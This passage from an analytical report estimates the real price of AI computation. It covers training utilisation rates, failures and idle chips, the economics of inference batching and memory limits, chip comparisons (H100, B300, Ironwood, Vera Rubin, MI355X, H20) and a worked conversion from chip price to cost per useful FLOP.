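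Newer chips cost more per hour, so a high absolute rate does not by itself make computation cheap. Reflection AI counts only the FLOP from weights. By the same count, DeepSeek's H800s delivered 342 TFLOP/s, so Beam's chips did 1.38 times as much useful work per hour, although their peak is 2.3 times as high. At these rates, the newer chip is cheaper per FLOP only if its hourly price is less than 1.38 times the H800's, whereas comparing peaks would put the break-even point at 2.3 times.

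Other developers have reached higher rates on similar chips. Tao and colleagues measured 768 TFLOP/s on 512 B300s with a model that has 15 billion active parameters, compared with Beam's 23 billion. Their figures are the best they observed, while Beam's comes from a production run on 12 times as many chips. Reflection AI also kept some of Beam's intermediate results in FP32 for numerical stability, which requires moving more data, and used the lower-power Max-Q version of the B300. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

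Utilisation was lower still in midtraining, a later stage that taught the model to handle longer texts. Reflection AI reports a median MFU of 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Attention made up only about 2% of the FLOP in pretraining but usually takes a larger share on long texts. The FLOP count omits attention, so the chips may have been busier than these percentages indicate. Cost still depends on how long the chips run, so applying 21% to the weight-only FLOP of these stages would understate their cost by 35% and 63% respectively.

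### Published figures and fleet averages

Developers choose which utilisation figures to publish and tend to publish high ones. Tao and colleagues selected the highest rate across the runs of each configuration. They suspected that problems in the computing environment caused the slower repeats but did not establish the cause. Lambda sells GPU time and presents its tuning as a reason to buy it. The industry norm of 35–45% is based on PaLM, Llama 3 and the 47% that NVIDIA advertises as the maximum for its Megatron-LM software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends more than 40% as a target, not as an average.

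Observations of whole fleets avoid this selection and give lower utilisation rates. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% on NVIDIA's internal clusters and 25.1% in a separate set of 608 jobs. In those 608 jobs, the range within one standard deviation of the average was 14% to 36%, which puts the price of a useful FLOP at about 2.8 to 7 times the price at peak.

The 608 jobs came from 26 users in an internal research group, who tried 80 configurations on a commercial cluster. All the jobs ran Megatron-LM, on between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. The 25% mean gives every job equal weight. Weighting jobs by their number of GPUs lowers it to 23%, as does excluding the 288-GPU jobs, where software had overstated the FLOP. The 25% figure is therefore, if anything, slightly high.

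These figures should apply reasonably well to other groups that run many experiments with standard software. *Mecellem Models*, from a different team using software based on the same NVIDIA library, reports 19–21%, which is well within the range. The figures are a poor guide to a single production run that lasts for months, because its developers have much more reason to tune it. A group without NVIDIA's expertise could get lower utilisation.

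The fleet-wide figure of 20% is less certain, because only about a fifth of workloads reported their MFU. Teams that set up reporting may pay more attention to efficiency, and the counting errors that Pedersen and colleagues found inflated some reported figures. Both effects would make the true average lower than 20%.

Leaked figures can be lower still. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an MFU of about 11% and owned around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The source is one unnamed person who saw an internal memo. At 11%, these GPUs do as much useful work as about 137,000 at 40%. The figure is low but not extraordinary for a fleet if it includes idle chips, but far below every language-model pretraining run in the table if it covers only running jobs. A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that most competitors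 also find it hard to exceed 40%.

### Model size and scale

Very small models can have utilisation rates far below the usual range. The recommender in *EvoSkillRec* reached 1.43% utilisation, so each useful FLOP cost 70 times as much as it would at peak. Such recommenders mostly look up entries in large tables, and each example took only 59 million FLOP. Utilisation rates from language models are unsuitable for these workloads.

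The small language models in *Mecellem Models* did much better but still reached only about 20%. One phase spread a 1.7-billion-parameter model over 400 H100s, so each GPU had little arithmetic to do before exchanging results with the others. This probably explains part of the low figure.

Large models need more chips, which adds communication and can lower utilisation. With default settings, Lowman and colleagues measured 44% utilisation for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, 24% for 70 billion on 16, and 29% for 405 billion on 128. After tuning, the models reached 55%, 50% and 53%, so most of the apparent drop at larger scale in these tests came from poor settings. None of the tests used more than 128 chips, so they are weak evidence about clusters of thousands.

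Utilisation did not fall steadily with scale across NVIDIA's 608 jobs either. The mean was between 20% and 25% at most sizes from 16 to 736 GPUs, then 35% at 1,024, 12% at 1,536, 24% at 2,944 and 14% at 5,888. Some of these groups are small, and the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs may well be restarts of the same run, since their utilisation differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The data support caution about very large jobs, but not a formula that subtracts a fixed number of percentage points each time the cluster doubles.

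### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilisation than dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. On Hopper chips, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B reached 32–39%, compared with 38–43% for the dense Llama 3. Good software can reduce this difference. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, throughput fell as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. With their new software, three models with about 7.4 billion active parameters all ran at 843–855 TFLOP/s, although the largest had almost twice as many total parameters as the smallest. The batch sizes differed, so this was not a controlled comparison.

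Uneven routing still lowers utilisation, because a trained model sends more tokens to some experts than to others, and the GPUs that hold the popular experts delay the rest. The best rates in the table were measured with tokens assigned at random, which avoids this delay. When Tao and colleagues used the model's own routing instead, throughput fell by about 1% for the smallest model, which kept all its experts on each GPU, and by about 9% for one that spread them over eight GPUs. A 9% loss would lower the utilisation of their 296-billion-parameter model from 34% to 31%.

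Memory is the other main constraint. All the experts take up memory, even those a given token does not use, so large models often have to recompute intermediate results rather than store them. In a test on four B300s, recomputing every layer cut peak memory by a quarter and throughput by 21%. The 1.2-trillion-parameter model needed recomputation, which helps explain why it ran no faster in an eight-bit format than the smaller models did in BF16.

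Huawei had similar problems with Pangu Ultra MoE, which started at 18.9% model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) on about 4,000 chips. The team reorganised communication, recomputed fewer results and moved heavily used experts between chips, and MFU rose to 30.0% on 6,000 chips. Tokens per second per chip rose by 60%, in line with the 59% increase in MFU, so the improvement does not come from a change in how FLOPs were counted.

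Part of Huawei's result depends on a model designed for the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 designs and found, for example, that 61 layers gave nearly 15% more training throughput than 66. A customer who trains an existing design on Ascend chips cannot make that choice. The simulator also underestimated training time, predicting 15.49 seconds for a step that took 17.20. At the predicted speed, MFU would have been 33%, so estimates should use a lower utilisation rate than a simulation predicts.

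### Software maturity

Utilisation on a new chip often starts low because the software is still configured for older chips. The 24% that Lowman and colleagues measured for the 70-billion-parameter model on B200s came from a configuration written for the A100. That configuration split individual matrices across eight GPUs and recomputed whole layers to save memory, but the B200 has enough memory to avoid most of this. New settings and other optimisations raised utilisation to 50%, which roughly halved the price per useful FLOP on the same hardware.

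Small software choices can affect training speed even in a carefully built system. Reflection AI found that one normalisation program delayed communication by occupying too many of each GPU's processors. Replacing it shortened Beam's training steps by 10%.

AMD's software has improved quickly from a weak start. According to SemiAnalysis, PyTorch's automated tests did not include the MI300X before December 2024, and AMD had added its MI300 chips within about four months. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work a customer might still have to do. To train the ZAYA1 model on MI300Xs, engineers at the AI company Zyphra and their partners searched for the fastest program for each matrix shape, stored the results in a table and wrote some programs themselves.

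They also had to adapt to the way AMD connects its chips. In an NVIDIA server, any group of GPUs can communicate at full speed. In an MI300X server, each pair has its own link of 64 gigabytes a second, so a GPU that works with n − 1 others has

bandwidth = (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second

A group of eight gets 448, but a group of four gets only 192. Anthony and colleagues therefore recommend dividing work across the whole server or not at all. Software copied from an NVIDIA system may not follow this rule, which would lower utilisation.

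Claims about scaling can't be used in place of an MFU. In a white paper on large-scale training, AMD (2025) reports near-linear scaling for a two-trillion-parameter model on MI300Xs. Throughput therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, so utilisation stayed about the same as the cluster grew, but it could have been 15% or 40% throughout.

Single-chip tests can give a rough utilisation rate for the MI300X. Llama 3's training reached 38–43% of the H100's peak, which is 52–59% of the rate an H100 sustains on matrix multiplication. On the same kind of work, the MI300X sustained 47% of its peak in late 2024, and the related MI300A later reached 58%. If large training runs on AMD chips lose the same share of their matrix multiplication rate, they should reach 24–34% of peak, or about 320–450 TFLOP/s on an MI300X. This range is an estimate, not a measurement from a training run,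 but it is safer than applying Llama 3's 40% to AMD's higher peak.

### Failures and idle chips

MFU covers only the time a run spends executing training steps. The utilisation over all paid hours is

average MFU × share of time spent on retained steps × share of paid chips in use

Retained steps are those that contribute to the final model, not those the run repeats after a failure. Reflection AI calls the share of total time spent on them goodput and reports 77.0% for Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining. Multiplying this by the 18% average MFU gives a utilisation of 13.9%. As a check, training on 23.8 trillion tokens at 6 × 23.4 billion FLOP each takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12.8% of what 6,144 chips could do at peak in that time. By either estimate, a useful FLOP cost at least 1.5 times as much as the steady-state 21% implies.

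The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to execute the first new step. At that rate, all the recoveries together would take about 17 hours, or 3% of the run. Using the cluster for other purposes took another 1.7 days. The run lost about five days in total, so roughly half of the lost time must have come from repeated work and unusually long recoveries.

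Restarts also slowed the steps that followed. The median time to regain 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes, and 19 times the run crashed again before fully recovering. This slow recovery is why the average MFU was 18% instead of 21%. An analyst who starts from 18% and subtracts the loss from slow recovery would count it twice.

Reflection AI relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Smaller runs should also lose less time. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, a 1,536-chip run would fail a quarter as often as Beam's, or about every 19 hours. An AMD case study advertises 72-hour stable runs for Zyphra on 1,536 MI300Xs, but a figure in marketing material is more likely to be a good result than an average.

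Spare chips also add to the cost. Reflection AI assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the main job and kept eight as spares, which ran lower-priority work until they were needed. If the spares had sat idle, utilisation across all the chips would have fallen from 13.9% to 12.3%.

Whole clusters can be idle between runs. The Information describes training as "bursty" because researchers use many GPUs at once, then need time to study the results before deciding what to run next.

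### Recommended ranges

The ranges below apply to the dense BF16 peak. Only the fleet row includes downtime and idle chips.

| Situation | Central estimate | Range | Price per useful FLOP ÷ price at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned large run on Hopper | 35% | 30–45% | 2.2–3.3 |
| Well-tuned large run on Blackwell | 30% | 20–45% | 2.2–5.0 |
| Ordinary research jobs | 25% | 15–35% | 2.9–6.7 |
| Whole fleet, over all paid hours | 15% | 10–25% | 4.0–10.0 |

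The Hopper estimate for well-tuned large runs assumes a mixture-of-experts model, which most recent large models are. For a dense model, 40% is a better central figure. The Blackwell range is wider because the evidence ranges from Beam's 21% on thousands of chips to about 50% in short tests on a few. Customers who rent chips for one run should multiply the figure by the expected goodput, which might be 75% for a team new to the hardware and 90% for an experienced one. If the FLOP estimate leaves out attention, the utilisation rate should also be lower, by about a tenth for DeepSeek-V3.

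A utilisation rate of 25–35% is reasonable for the MI300X, and 20–30% for Ascend. The PaLM training run supports 35–45% for dense models on TPUs, though both the run and the chip are old. The Hopper range is a reasonable starting point for the A100, because its software has had longer to mature and its lower peak is easier to approach. The table of runs has no entry for Amazon's Trainium. A buyer could provisionally use the Ascend range, since Trainium also depends on software outside NVIDIA's ecosystem, but a few hours of test training would give a much better estimate.

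For ordinary research jobs, the central rate of 25% is the mean of NVIDIA's 608 jobs, and the range covers about one standard deviation either side. This range suits groups that change their models often and have little time to tune each one. Its lower half is appropriate for models under about five billion parameters, or for settings copied from an older chip.

If jobs average 20–25% utilisation while they run and occupy 60–90% of the paid chip-hours, fleet utilisation is between 12% and 23%. The occupancy figures are assumptions, since few owners publish theirs. Beam's 13–14% over its whole pretraining period falls within this range, even though the cluster was devoted mainly to one run. An owner whose chips spend most of their time on mature, well-tuned runs could justify 25%, while 10% is more suitable for one with frequent gaps between experiments.

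## Costing inference, where memory often sets the limit

The utilisation rates above are for training. Inference, running a finished model for users, can use less than 1% of a chip's peak even with perfect software, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Price per peak FLOP is therefore a worse guide to the cost of inference than to the cost of training, and it can rank chips in the wrong order.

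### Reading the prompt and generating tokens

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip rereads all the weights for every token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

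As calculated earlier, an H100 can perform 295 FLOP in BF16 for every byte it reads. Generating text for one user takes only 2 FLOP per two-byte weight, or 1 FLOP per byte. At a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, this limits the chip to 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.34% of its peak.

Llama 3 8B has about 16 GB of weights in a 16-bit format. Processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes 131 trillion FLOP, not counting attention, which an H100 could finish in 0.13 seconds at its peak. Generating an answer of 1,024 tokens takes an eighth as many FLOP, but the chip has to read all 16 GB of weights once for each token, which takes at least 4.9 seconds in total. Generation therefore takes 97% of the time, although it accounts for only 11% of the arithmetic.

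SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Model FLOPs utilization* therefore recommends measuring the efficiency of this phase by memory-bandwidth utilisation (MBU) instead, which is the data the model needs to read per second divided by the peak bandwidth. If an H100 generates 125 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3 8B, it reads 2 TB/s, so its MBU is 60%, while its MFU is 0.2%. The MBU correctly implies that better software could make the same process at most 1.7 times as fast, whereas the MFU suggests that a 500-fold gain is possible.

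### Batching

Providers raise utilisation by generating tokens for many users at once, so that each weight serves the whole batch. But every user also needs a KV cache, which stores attention data for the earlier tokens. The chip has to read this cache for each new token as well:

time per token = (bytes of weights + users × bytes of cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 1.07 GB per user at 8,192 tokens. The table applies the formula to an H100 at $3.60 an hour, the price used earlier for the hypothetical chip. It assumes full memory bandwidth and leaves out the time for reading prompts.

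| Users | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Share of BF16 peak | Cost per million generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 | 0.3% | $5.10 |
| 8 | 136 | 1,090 | 1.8% | $0.92 |
| 32 | 67 | 2,130 | 3.4% | $0.47 |
| 56 | 44 | 2,460 | 4.0% | $0.41 |

Serving 32 users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token elevenfold, but each user gets a third of the original speed. Adding another 24 users saves only another 14%, because the chip then spends most of its time reading caches, which users can't share. With 56 users, weights and caches fill 76 of the H100's 80 GB. Shorter texts allow bigger batches, but 295 users with about 1,650 tokens each would fill the memory and still reach only about 20% of peak FLOPS.

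Measurements show the same trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports tests on a server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips in May 2026. With one request at a time, the server processed 59 tokens per second per chip, including prompt tokens, and the user received 57 tokens per second. With 256 simultaneous requests, throughput rose 38-fold to 2,256 tokens per second per chip, while each user's speed fell to 9 tokens per second. Both throughput and speed per user were lower with 512 requests than with 256.

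The range can be even wider. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites November results from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons for Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's newest rack system. The system generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. If both tests used the same number of chips, each token cost 61 times as much with five requests, but each user received text five times as fast.

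Speculative decoding eases the trade-off by using idle arithmetic units. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) tested a version of this technique, multi-token prediction, on NVIDIA's GB200. They found that it gave up to two to three times the throughput at some speeds between 70 and 140 tokens per second per user. The benefit shrinks in large batches, where fewer arithmetic units are idle. Hardware counters also overstate the useful work, because they include the FLOP used on rejected predictions.

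### Cost per million tokens

Because utilisation varies so much with batch size, buyers usually compare chips by the cost of a million tokens at a stated speed per user:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 10^6 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

This measure reflects losses from memory, communication and software, and it doesn't require a FLOP count or a peak FLOPS figure. The comparison has to include speed, because a chip that is cheapest at 20 tokens per second may be unable to reach 200.

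SemiAnalysis publishes such figures through an open benchmark, which it called InferenceMAX until it released *InferenceX v2* in February 2026. Chen and colleagues write that the original software sent random text to a server and varied the number of simultaneous requests to find the best throughput at each speed. The standard tests use about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out for chat, 1,000 in and 8,000 out for reasoning, and 8,000 in and 1,000 out for summarising. AMD and NVIDIA help configure their own chips, so the results reflect well-tuned systems.

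Some forecasts still need a price per FLOP. If the cost covers both prompt and generated tokens, the conversion is

price per realised FLOP = cost per token ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Inference takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, instead of training's 6, because it has no backward pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs 98 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts an owner's hourly cost for the MI355X at $1.50. At that rate, in the May test with 256 requests, a million tokens would cost $0.185 and 10^18 useful FLOP would cost $1.88. The same number of FLOP would cost $72 with one request and $0.04 at the chip's FP4 peak. A forecast that uses a single price per FLOP for inference therefore assumes a particular batch size, even if it is unstated.

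Some sources divide the whole cost of inference by the number of generated tokens only, which can distort the conversion from cost per token to cost per FLOP. In a test with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the cost assigned to each generated token covers the processing of about nine tokens, so the FLOP count has to include all of them.

The other problem is caching. AI agents resend long histories with each step, and servers reuse stored results instead of recomputing them. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), agents' work now dominates inference traffic, and over 95% of the input in the paper's benchmark comes from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gives a price of $0.011 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X at 50 tokens per second per user. The formula would then put the chip at 37% of its FP4 peak. If the chip computes only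 a twentieth of the tokens, the true figure is about 2%, close to the May result.

Forecasters can avoid the conversion by working in tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips serve one model, Kimi K2.6. Forecasters can also rate chips with an Epoch AI index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this index, capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, as Li reports separately.

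### Ironwood against B200 and B300

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) reported the first independent InferenceX results for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. The tests ran Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. They did not use speculative decoding, and the same chips processed the prompt and generated the output. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens, counting both input and output, cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on NVIDIA's B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

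These prices use the estimated cost to an outside company that buys the chips. The published ratios imply about $1.21 an hour for Ironwood, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. Google's own cost for Ironwood is lower, at $1.03 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*.

At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's lead grew to 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, close to the 47% and 91% expected from peak FP8 rates. Large batches and long prompts give the chips a lot of arithmetic to do, so the peak matters more here than at high speeds. At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood's advantage over the B200 was only 23%.

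The conditions favoured Ironwood in some ways. It has no FP4 units, and NVIDIA's chips were still cheaper when they used FP4, at some loss of quality. At the slow setting, Ironwood users also waited longer for the first token, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 on the B200. On the other hand, Google's software for outside customers was new and did not yet support disaggregated serving, which assigns the two phases to separate groups of chips.

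The results improved after Google added it. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested agentic work in November and found that, on the Qwen3.5 model, Ironwood in FP8 beat the GB300 in FP8 at every speed and roughly matched the GB300 in FP4. NVIDIA's FP4 results were still ahead on the GLM-5.2 model.

### Vera Rubin against GB200

The evidence on Vera Rubin is less direct. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analysed results that CoreWeave measured on a pre-production rack and that SemiAnalysis had not verified. The test ran DeepSeek R1 in NVFP4 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, using speculative decoding and disaggregated serving. SemiAnalysis put the owner's hourly cost per GPU at $3.57 for Vera Rubin and $1.84 for GB200.

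Tokens cost about 1.5 times as much on a GB200 running July 2026 software as on Vera Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200 to 250. Above 250, the GB200 could not serve the model. Comparing dense NVFP4 peaks per dollar gives Vera Rubin a 1.8-fold advantage at every speed, which overstates its advantage at low speeds and understates it at high speeds. For BF16 training, the same hourly costs make each peak FLOP 21% more expensive on Vera Rubin than on GB200.

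Rubin's memory bandwidth doesn't fully explain the result either. It is 2.8 times Blackwell's, or 1.4 times per dollar, which fits the gain at low speeds but not the threefold gain at high speeds. Lower communication delays and less overhead in small batches may explain the rest.

At 350 tokens per second, which only Vera Rubin could reach, a million generated tokens cost $4.18. DeepSeek R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so with nine tokens processed for each one generated, 10^18 useful FLOP cost about $6.30, over 200 times the price at the dense NVFP4 peak.

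Claims of larger savings depend on the baseline and the speed chosen for comparison. Against CoreWeave's own baseline, a GB200 with 2025 software, Vera Rubin was almost eight times cheaper at 150 tokens per second. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises up to 35 times lower cost than GB300 on agentic work, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review those results. A ratio that large can occur when the systems are compared at a speed the older one barely reaches. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than GB300 in the MLPerf benchmark, which would mean 1.3 times as many tokens per dollar at SemiAnalysis's hourly costs.

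### Where peak rankings fail

The table compares how many tokens per dollar the first chip delivers relative to the second, as predicted from dense peaks and as measured.

| Comparison | Predicted from peak | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood against B200, FP8 | 1.5 | 1.5 at 20 tokens/s per user; 1.2 at 100 |
| Ironwood against B300, FP8 | 1.9 | 2.0 at 20; 1.5 at 100 |
| Vera Rubin against GB200, NVFP4 | 1.8 | 1.5 up to 100; 3 at 200–250 |
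| GB300 against MI355X, FP4, agentic | 0.97 | almost 8 at 97 |

The ranking holds in the first three rows, but in the last row the peak figures put the MI355X slightly ahead. Memory bandwidth per dollar would also favour it, since both chips have 8 TB/s and the MI355X costs a third less per hour. The GB300's advantages are more mature software and fast links across 72 GPUs, compared with eight for the MI355X.

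Software alone can greatly change inference speed on similar hardware. The MI355X has 12% more peak FLOP/s than the B200, the same bandwidth and more memory, yet in May the B200 ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro about five times as fast at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis attributes almost all of the gap to software. By the summer, agentic work at 50 tokens per second cost only 48% more on the MI355X than on the B200.

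### Software gains on unchanged chips

MI355X throughput rose 11- to 14-fold between 2 and 21 May, with both tests in FP4 and at the same speed. SemiAnalysis's headline figure of a 110-fold increase in 26 days starts from a barely usable 2.4 tokens per second per user and includes the gain from switching from FP8 to FP4.

NVIDIA's chips started with better software and gained less. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that, at 50 tokens per second per user, B200 throughput on the same model rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks. The B300 improved threefold in less than a week with one serving program.

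Gains are usually smaller once a model has been in use for a while. Between the last two MLPerf rounds, NVIDIA's software raised throughput by up to 1.6 times, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA claimed a doubling in the round before. Lambda, which also submits results, gained only 9% on its B200s in six months. New approaches can still bring large improvements at particular speeds. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes an engine called TileRT that reached 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with the usual software.

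An estimate of cost per token should include a date as well as a speed. An estimate made in the first weeks after a model's release may be several times too high for the following year. For a model that providers have already tuned, the MLPerf results are consistent with the cost staying the same or falling by up to half over the next six months.

### The H20

Price per peak FLOP can be very misleading, as it is for NVIDIA's H20, the reduced version of the H100 for China. Export rules limited the chip's arithmetic much more than its memory. Epoch AI estimates that it offers only 0.31 to 0.32 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

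| | H100 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| FLOP per byte at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 295 | 37 |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar, relative to H100 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Bandwidth per dollar, relative to H100 | 1 | 2.6 |

The last row follows from Epoch AI's ratio, which implies that an H20 costs about 47% as much as an H100. These prices cover only the chip. Servers, buildings and networks add costs that don't shrink with the chip's price, so the H20's real advantage in bandwidth per dollar is smaller.

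Whether the H20 or the H100 is cheaper for inference depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. Suppose each chip serves Llama 3 8B to 32 users, processing prompts at peak FLOP/s and generating tokens at full memory bandwidth. For a request with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, the H20 needs 2.1 times as much chip time as the H100, but its price is 47% of the H100's, so the cost per request is about the same. If the lengths are reversed, as in reasoning tasks, the H20 costs about 40% as much per request. For training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, it would cost about three times as much as the H100.

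These ratios come from specifications and can't be checked against the first InferenceMAX release, which covered seven other chips. The closest evidence comes from AMD's MI300X, which also has more memory and bandwidth than the H100. It did poorly in the matrix-multiplication tests described earlier. But Chen and colleagues found that it performed strongly against the H100 when running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 20 to 30 tokens per second per user, which they attribute to its memory.

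Buyers spent about $18 billion on the H20 between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, but these sales are little evidence of its value because Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100 instead.

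## Computing a price per realised FLOP

The full conversion divides a chip's lifetime cost by the useful FLOP it performs in that time. For an H100 kept busy at 35% utilisation, 10^18 useful FLOP cost about $1.17. An estimate based only on the chip's price and peak FLOPS gives $0.21.

### From chip price to FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. Suppose the chip runs for four years.

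1. Four years contain 4 × 365 × 86,400 = 1.26 × 10^8 seconds.
2. At a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the chip would perform 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.
3. Dividing by $26,000 gives 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.
4. At 35% utilisation, a dollar buys 1.7 × 10^18 useful FLOP. At 25%, it buys 1.2 × 10^18.

Expressed as a price, 10^18 FLOP cost $0.21 at peak, $0.60 at 35% utilisation and $0.83 at 25%.

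The hardware's service life matters as much as its purchase price, but some estimates ignore it and charge the full price to a single training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. They put the cost of the run itself at only about $40 million, including energy, because the chips were still valuable afterwards.

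### Server, network, building and power

A chip also needs a server and a network. Cottier and colleagues estimate the total cost by multiplying the chip price by 1.64 to include the server, then by 1.23 to include the network between servers. For a $26,000 H100, the total is about $52,400.

Large buyers pay much less. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000, or $23,750 per GPU, less than Epoch AI's price for the chip alone. Network, storage and other items brought the total for a typical hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) to $250,000 per server, or $31,250 per GPU. The figure of 1.64 comes from the prices of NVIDIA's own DGX servers around the launch of three older chips, whereas hyperscalers usually buy cheaper, customised servers.

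Other buyers may pay prices closer to the higher estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes more than $450,000 for a DGX server with eight H200s. Prices have also risen since 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, when memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by far more than their own costs had increased. The $31,250 figure is therefore reasonable for a large company that bought in 2025, but probably too low for a new purchase.

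Financing adds interest, or the return the owner could have earned elsewhere. Analysts include it through a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that the owner has to recover each year:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the annual discount rate and n is the life in years. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings in its cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre. A rate of 9% and a life of about five and a half years would give 0.24. At the same rate, a four-year life gives 0.31, so $31,250 of equipment costs about $9,650 a year, or $1.10 an hour.

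Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical building cost of $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, including land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. A DGX server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU, so the building costs about $17,850 per GPU. At an annual factor of 0.13, that is $0.26 an hour.

Electricity is the smallest of these items:

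1.275 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 per kWh = $0.09 an hour

The 0.71 is average power draw as a share of the maximum, and the 1.14 adds cooling and other overheads. Both figures and the electricity price come from Epoch AI's model.

The table adds up the hourly costs of an H100 and divides the total by the useful FLOP it performs in an hour. The last row shows a rental price for comparison.

| Costs included | Cost per hour | 10^18 FLOP at peak | At 35% | At 25% |
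|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only, $26,000 over four years | $0.74 | $0.21 | $0.60 | $0.83 |
| Server, network and storage, $31,250 | $0.89 | $0.25 | $0.72 | $1.00 |
| With financing at 9% | $1.10 | $0.31 | $0.88 | $1.24 |
| With building | $1.37 | $0.38 | $1.10 | $1.53 |
| With electricity | $1.45 | $0.41 | $1.17 | $1.63 |
| Rental, October 2026 | $2.74 | $0.77 | $2.20 | $3.08 |

The step from the first row to the second is too small, because the two rows use prices from different kinds of buyer. The $1.45 also leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes. Even so, it is close to two other estimates. Patel and Nishball use $1.42 an hour, excluding any rental margin. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, based on DGX H100 servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt per year, or about $1.57 per GPU-hour.

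Location has little effect on these totals, since IT equipment makes up most of the cost and sells for similar prices worldwide. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the $1.45 by 6%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) likewise estimates that a US data centre spends less than 5% of its revenue on electricity under its main assumptions.

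### Chip price, ownership cost or rent

The chip price works for tracking hardware improvements because it excludes changes in rents, interest rates and building costs, but it understates what anyone pays for computation. It can also mislead in comparisons between vendors. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes TPUs look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

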